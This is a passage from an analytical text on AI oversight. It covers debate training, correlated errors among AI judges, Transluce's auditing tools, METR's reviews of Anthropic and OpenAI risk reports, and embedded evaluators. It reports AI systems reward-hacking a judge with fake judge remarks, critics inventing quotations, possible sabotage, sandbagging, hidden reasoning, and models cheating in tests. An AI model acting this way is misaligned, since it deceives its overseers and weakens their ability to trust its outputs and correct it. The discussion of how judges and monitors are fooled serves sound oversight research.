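Almost all of these experiments used models not trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

Without an opposing critic, the model learned to win over the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained it against a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the answer key. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly,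 but it also made the accuracy last, which is more valuable when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. It learned these tricks because its reward depended on beating the other side. Even a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions became adversarial, because the reward outweighed the instructions. Because a critic is also rewarded for persuading the overseer, she needs some way to check what it tells her.

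### Slanted arguments and right verdicts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit people's attachment to what they hear first. The story's evidence stayed the same. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit, and only 30% of judges could tell which side's arguments had been rewritten.

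The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller than the one measured. They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

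A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many sets of true statements can support the same correct conclusion. A debater can choose which set to present, and how to order and frame it, to influence what else the judge comes to believe.

Suppose two agents debate whether the overnight changes at the booking company made the site faster. The winner gives a fair average for all five kinds of page. Neither agent mentions that customers now stay logged in for 24 hours, because it would help neither of them win. The reviewer gets the right answer about speed but doesn't learn that accounts are being left open. She would do better to have them debate whether the changes should go live, since the agent arguing against would gain from finding the worst thing in them. But the broader question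 also gives the other agent room for a much longer defence.

### False cases that are too long to refute

An honest debater can lose when the opposing argument is too long to check. Suppose an agent uses a 1,000-step argument to defend the false claim that the changes are safe. One step is subtly wrong, and the agent doesn't know which. Its opponent can tell from experience that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step in the time available. A random guess would miss the bad step 99.9% of the time, and the judge would then side with the false claim. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It contradicts the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because building the argument took much less work than finding the flaw.

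In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solved part of the problem by designing debates that an honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. This helps when the honest side can carry out a procedure that settles the question, but obfuscated arguments are still a danger when nobody has such a procedure.

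In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks its claim into steps. The estimator only has to say how likely each step is to be true, without finding a flaw. The prover can then object that a particular estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step until the judge can settle it.

In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is too low, because it can't locate the flaw either. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

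But if the estimate for each step had been 99.99%, the answer would have been about 90%. The verdict therefore depends on differences too small for anyone to establish. The guarantee that an honest prover can win assumes that its claim has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A true claim supported only by a long and fragile chain of reasoning could lose. The proposal also relies on the judge getting the small final questions right and on training that finds the winning strategies. It protects the overseer from accepting a false case, but it also means rejecting some true ones. That trade-off is reasonable when the question is whether a dangerous system is safe, but harder to justify for routine changes to a website.

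### Whether a second AI is independent

Opposed incentives don't help with a mistake that both sides make. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model and neither recognises a certain security hole, Bob can't point it out however much he would gain. Using a different company's model may not help much either, because developers train their models on similar text by similar methods.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An overseer who uses one leading model to grade another could therefore get an inflated score even if unrelated companies built the two models.

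*SLMJury* (2026) shows that a panel can add little when its members share their errors. The best single judge, a small language model, was right about 89.55% of the time when it marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten three-member juries reached 89.61%. Three judges of that accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 97% by majority vote. An overseer who treats three approvals from such a jury as independent will be far too confident.

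Variety seems to help when judges discuss a case. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed models from several companies. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the fall may be due to chance. Judges in the minority on those uniform panels gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The researchers had also given the mixed panels varied demographic profiles, so the benefit may not come only from using different models.

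The overseer can test for shared blind spots by planting known flaws and recording which ones each model misses. When two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 planted flaws, the second is useful only if it catches some of the 20 that the first missed.

### AI systems built for oversight

Developers can also make an overseer different by training it only for oversight. Transluce, a research organisation that Jacob Steinhardt co-founded, builds such systems. A harmful reply may appear only once in many thousands of conversations, but it is easy to recognise, so developers can automatically reward a search program for finding one.

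*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes two of Transluce's tools. Docent helps people turn a vague worry, such as flattery, into precise criteria that can be applied to a large collection of transcripts. Investigator agents learn to find situations in which a model meets such criteria. In one case, an investigator playing a distressed user got the AI model Qwen to recommend self-harm. A company seeking approval would not choose to include that conversation in a summary. The investigators find what a model can do but not how often it does it, so Transluce also builds simulated users who behave more like real ones.

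Transluce has also trained *explainers*, which describe what makes a neuron, a unit inside a model, become active. Another model uses the description to predict when the neuron will be active, and a program scores the description by comparing those predictions with recordings of the neuron. An explainer built on a model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. This suggests that outsiders can build useful overseers without matching the leading developers' resources.

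One objection is that the explainer will learn to write whatever descriptions score well, even if they are inaccurate. Testing descriptions against the recordings makes this harder than if a judge only read them, since a description that merely sounds good will predict badly. But the scoring model still has to interpret the description. Suppose a neuron is active when a customer cancels a booking at the last minute. The accurate description gets 84 of 100 predictions right, because the scoring model is poor at judging what counts as last minute, while the cruder "mentions of cancelling" gets 90. Training will then favour the cruder description. Transluce accepts that something like this is probably happening. When it compared its explainer's descriptions with human ones and checked some by hand, the higher-scoring descriptions seemed better. Spot checks by the people who built the explainer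 are limited evidence, but other researchers can repeat the scoring on any model whose internals they can see.

A model trained to avoid whatever an investigator catches may only learn to fail in ways the investigator misses. Penalising worrying passages in its chain of thought carries the same risk. Using investigators only for audits gives the model less chance to learn their weaknesses, but then they can't directly improve its behaviour.

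Outsiders also need access to the model. They can run an investigator on any model they can send messages to, but an explainer needs recordings from inside the model. If the developer keeps the model's internals private, outsiders can't use even an independently built explainer unless the developer gives them access.

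## Outside reviews of AI developers' own risk reports

Outsiders who cannot look inside a model can still check whether its developer reasons well about it. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, review several of its risk reports in this way. Anthropic picks the evidence and writes the argument. METR reads the report, usually in a fuller version than the public gets, asks questions and publishes a critique. METR does not regard these reviews as a substitute for assessments in which an outsider gathers the evidence and builds the case itself.

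A reviewer in this position can find conclusions that don't follow, unsupported steps and wording that overstates a result. Evidence that the developer left out is much harder to find. Suppose Boeing had written a risk report on MCAS and left out the simulator session in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. To learn about the session, a reviewer would have had to notice that the report assumed pilots respond within four seconds, and ask whether anyone had tested this. Boeing would then have had to disclose the session or lie about it.

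### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's first report of this kind, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not quite negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

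According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), over about ten weeks Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR also got written answers and spoke to key staff. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides revised their documents, the revised review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

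METR uncovered a mistake that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. This mattered because such pressure makes a chain of thought less reliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company, and a reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have repeated it.

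METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals without writing anything about them, in which case tests that relied on the model's written reasoning would miss them.

METR still relied on Anthropic's word for much of its evidence. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It had planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR warned that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

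### Assurances about GPT-5

The written answers in the pilot came from an *assurance checklist*, which METR had introduced two months earlier when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. In that evaluation, METR ran its own tests and built its own argument, so OpenAI had much less control over it than Anthropic had over its risk report. But some of the argument's premises were facts that only OpenAI knew.

METR's staff searched GPT-5's chain of thought for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on their tests. The search would have been worthless if training had taught the model to leave such thoughts out, and METR could not observe the training, so it had to ask OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

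METR published the full list of assumptions with the pilot review. These include assumptions that the developer has not rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning, that nobody has seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and that METR has had the tools it needs to get the model's best performance. When METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it summarised OpenAI's assurances in a table and stated there that it had not independently verified them and was assuming they were true.

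OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that post. They had also reviewed the GPT-5 report, and METR's Lucas Sato said the material removed from it included the exact language of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said this had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. The arrangement was much the same in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with the help of OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and again needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

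A checklist is still much better than a general request for relevant information because, like a narrow question to the coding agent about deleted tests, it leaves little room for omission. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, which would allow many more people to recognize a false one. That protects against lying more than against honest mistakes like the one about training pressure, which was discovered because METR kept asking.

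### Judging what the public may not see

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redacted passages. Readers of such a document cannot tell a trade secret from an embarrassment, but somebody who has read both versions can. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* judged the redactions by the four criteria it had used in the pilot:

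- **Scope:** what sort of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

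Anthropic had labelled four of the redacted passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR largely accepted these labels, but thought the safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own security and that part of one passage could have been made public with little downside. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

These criteria cover only text that Anthropic removed from the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. Some of the answers changed METR's judgment. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic had not investigated why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause, but readers of the review don't learn what the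 cause was.

In another private answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems with a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It also said the model was probably worse at this than the report indicated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught. Readers of the public report could not have made the second adjustment.

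METR also had evidence that Anthropic had not selected. Its own tests had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR cited these results as one reason to doubt that Anthropic's assessment would have caught every serious kind of misbehaviour. It also complained that the report made few predictions that could turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the same complaint about AI companies in general, and worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" the companies' safety claims before the companies have made claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

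Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It didn't veto it, and the only change was that METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the two models' training had differed. Nobody can conclude much from the lack of vetoes among published reviews, since a vetoed review would not be published. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, outsiders would have known it was missing and could have drawn their own conclusions, as the regulator does in the models of disclosure.

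Anthropic improved its report in response to METR's first review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. This process produces better reports, but the final report and review make the developer's unaided work look better than it was. METR published both reviews and recommends the earlier one.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's next review, in May 2026, was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about *automated research*, the danger that AI systems could take over research and development and speed it up beyond what people can manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe this way. Most of its tests of model autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

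The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold, although three had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

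Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else, and had counted the missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people ended up thinking the model probably didn't meet the threshold and one didn't say. The miscount is small, but it made the result appear unanimous.

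METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes larger problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The published result would have been the same if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

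METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. The title named the stricter safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to apply, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". This is plausible, but nobody measured the effect. Anthropic then asked the five people with worrying answers to explain themselves, but apparently not the 11 with reassuring ones, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured.

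Even a neutral survey might not have been reliable. In a 2025 experiment, METR had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the result is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how AI affects their work. METR also pointed out a gap in the argument. AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could greatly speed up progress without fully automating research.

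An attentive outsider could have found the five original answers in the model's system card. The survey's questions and the missing answer came from Anthropic's correspondence with METR, so finding them required a reviewer with access and a company willing to answer.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. But METR had also done its own testing of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low.

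METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was probably safe, but found that Anthropic had not shown it. A headline reporting only the agreement would be true but would suggest that Anthropic had proved its case. The difference hardly matters for Opus 4.6, which has had months of uneventful public use, but it matters a great deal for the next model. A company has no such record when it decides whether to release a model, and never gets one for a model it uses only internally. In those cases the developer's argument may be nearly all there is to judge by, and METR had just found one of these arguments too weak to rely on.

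### An acceleration just under two

This difficulty arose in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Its system card reported that the model made staff about four times as productive. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress, Anthropic's threshold at the time for a "dramatic acceleration", would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

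Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reached a very different answer. It took the figure to mean that every technical employee worked four times as fast. Its rough formula assumes that computing power for experiments stays the same, and raises the staff's speedup to the power 0.55 to estimate the speedup in research on algorithms. This gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Algorithms account for perhaps two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be roughly 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, not 40 times.

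Redwood doubted that the true boost was anywhere near four, and its formula is only an informed guess. But the same survey result could mean Anthropic was far from its threshold or most of the way there, depending on a conversion that the company had not published.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the threshold for automated AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's clearest evaluations no longer showed gains in ability. METR reviewed two sections of the *Risk Report*, with much more evidence for one than the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, METR could also draw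 on extensive data from an eleven-week assessment of the company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on the pace of its research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have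 been more informative than "less than two".

This is framing by threshold. If Anthropic's estimate is 1.97, and estimates of this kind fall within 0.3 of the truth about two-thirds of the time, with errors that follow a bell curve, then the chance that the true figure is above two is 46%. If the estimate had been 1.3, the chance would have been about 1%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes both estimates, so readers can't tell from it whether the company is far from its threshold or may well have passed it.

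Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its central estimate was below two, and according to Brinsa it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Both points favour "less than two" over "roughly two". If the best guess in the example is lowered to 1.85 to allow for this, the chance of being above two falls to 31%. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism, which a company intent on concealment would be unlikely to do. Neither METR's account nor Brinsa's establishes why Anthropic chose the public wording.

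Even so, few readers would take "not yet" to mean a chance of nearly one in three. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing its estimate with a range and its doubts about whether the true value was above or below two. An overseer who reads that a threshold has not yet been reached should ask how far below it the estimate is and how large the error might be. METR could answer both questions because Anthropic had invited it to read the private version. The Next Web reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not yet asked for one.

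## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report because some METR staff were working inside the company. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its employees. Someone who reviews a risk report starts from the developer's argument, but an embedded evaluator can also look for evidence the developer left out.

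Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its case for embedding mainly on timing. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. But a model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. An outsider who tests only the finished model also learns little about how well the company monitors its systems or responds to alarms. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

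A more ordinary evaluation from September 2026 shows how little information an outside evaluator may have. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from material that Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

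### What "embedded" can mean

How useful embedded evaluators are to the public depends on what they may see, who chooses their questions, who pays them, whether they may publish, what the company may remove, and who can end the arrangement. A company can be generous on one of these terms and strict on another. An evaluator with complete access but no right to publish could help the company fix its problems without the public learning of them. One that may publish anything but sees only the tests the company selects could end up publishing a flattering selection under its own name.

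Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language account for InternetUA (2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

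A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
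|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
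| What the company may keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about these limits | What kind of thing is missing and whether the redaction was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

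METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. The agreement specifies the run, and METR decides what to look for in it. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study models' internal activity during training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

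Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. The pilot is only a first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. The timing is awkward because Transluce will probably be writing its report while the terms of the larger project are still open.

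The rule about internal models could distort a report more than any redaction. If Transluce found that a released model deceives users in 2% of difficult tests and an internal model does so in 12%, it would be allowed to publish only the 2% figure. Readers would have an accurate figure for the model they use, but none for the one OpenAI's staff use and may build on. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company can see both figures.

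Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, and may help staff speak more freely. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are best at finding. If a Boeing engineer had told an evaluator under this rule about the pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond, the evaluator could have looked for one of the six documents that mentioned the result. Without a document, the evaluator would have needed Boeing to confirm the story before publishing it.

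### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed result of embedding so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI doing the research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time workers inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse the data.

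METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

This estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR calculated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

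METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Whether that meets Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration" depends on how AI's share is counted. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's current policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires that AI could plausibly be the cause. Suppose progress has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit. Anthropic has reached the threshold if the whole increase counts because AI caused most of it, but not if only AI's share counts, which gives a rate of 1.8.

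Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

### From trusting Anthropic to trusting METR

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk freely.

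Before the assessment, the public had to take Anthropic's word for both the evidence and the conclusion. It can now rely on a second organisation that has seen much of the evidence and has no AI model to sell. That is a real improvement, but the public now depends on METR to select and interpret the evidence, and METR's own understanding still rests largely on Anthropic's records and staff. If Anthropic's data contain a mistake that neither organisation has noticed, METR will pass it on to everyone else.

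How much this matters depends on how clear the evidence was. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Five equally careful teams might have arrived at 1.3, 1.6, 2, 2.4 and 3, and the public has only one team's estimate. If the evidence had pointed to one answer, any competent evaluator would have given it, and readers would only have needed to trust METR's honesty.

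Readers could challenge the evidence that METR did publish. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter redrew METR's graph of the index in several ways and thought the points also fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This is one person's quick fit to a few points, so it is no reason to discard METR's estimate. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can challenge the redacted evidence in this way.

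Findings that something is absent are particularly hard to judge when the evaluators work inside an AI company. Readers need to know where the evaluators looked before they can decide how much weight to give such a finding. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central findings that it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

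METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right well, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the models of disclosure, a regulator who knows that a result exists can treat silence about it as bad news. That inference is much weaker here, because Anthropic has a reason to hide any result that would help its competitors, whether the result is reassuring or alarming.

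Anthropic's reason is serious. If AI is speeding up AI research dangerously fast, publishing exactly how could make the problem worse. The records that best explain a company's progress are probably the ones its competitors would most like to read, so even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would want to remove many of them. METR's work on other subjects has needed less secrecy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

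The right that Anthropic used in November was also broader than the one it described in October. The assessment had begun two months before the October announcement, under terms that covered any non-public information. The newer terms list narrow categories, one of which is how Anthropic's models are built. If the company interprets that category to include anything that might help a competitor, it could remove just as much from a future report on the same subject.

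### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, and the company repeated the comparison in October. US regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, where they work alongside the staff they supervise. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) calls the comparison deeply misleading. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

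Gyges is right about the difference in power. A bank cannot refuse an examiner, and a regulator can order it to change what it does, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. But METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings. Bank examination reports and ratings are normally confidential, so a bank's customers don't learn what its examiners think of it.

The history of bank supervision also gives little reason to think that legal power is enough. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its failures before the 2008 crisis. Beim found a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up and often deferred to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The review drew on interviews with staff, so it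 is good evidence of how they saw their workplace, but it could not measure how many decisions that culture changed.

The New York Fed hired new specialists after the crisis, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to change her finding. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of about 46 hours of conversations she secretly recorded. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her purely because of her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, which left the factual dispute unsettled.

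The recordings come from one examiner at one bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined safeguards against capture in a 2019 report on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It warned that weak documentation of decisions about large banks left the agency more exposed to capture. If nobody records why an examiner softened a finding, a later reviewer can't tell whether the bank produced new evidence or just complained.

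The best numbers come from *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares how federal and state examiners, applying the same rules, rated the same US banks. The comparison is possible because the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set in advance. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures.

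This is much stronger evidence than the New York cases, because the fixed schedule stops banks from choosing the easier examiner for a difficult year. It also complicates the usual explanation that examiners are lenient because of friendships and hopes of future jobs. The researchers found no support for the job motive among state examiners. Leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources.

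Individual examiners differ too. In *Noisy Experts?* (2024), Agarwal, Seru and two colleagues found that who examined a bank helped to predict its rating, even among banks with the same finances. Examiners gave about half the weight in their overall ratings to management quality, which is a matter of judgement. Assessing an AI company's safety practices probably involves at least as much judgement, and far fewer people have done it.

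### Friends, funders and the right to stay

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some people from AI labs. Gyges argues that this disclosure understates the problem, and that many METR employees would have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

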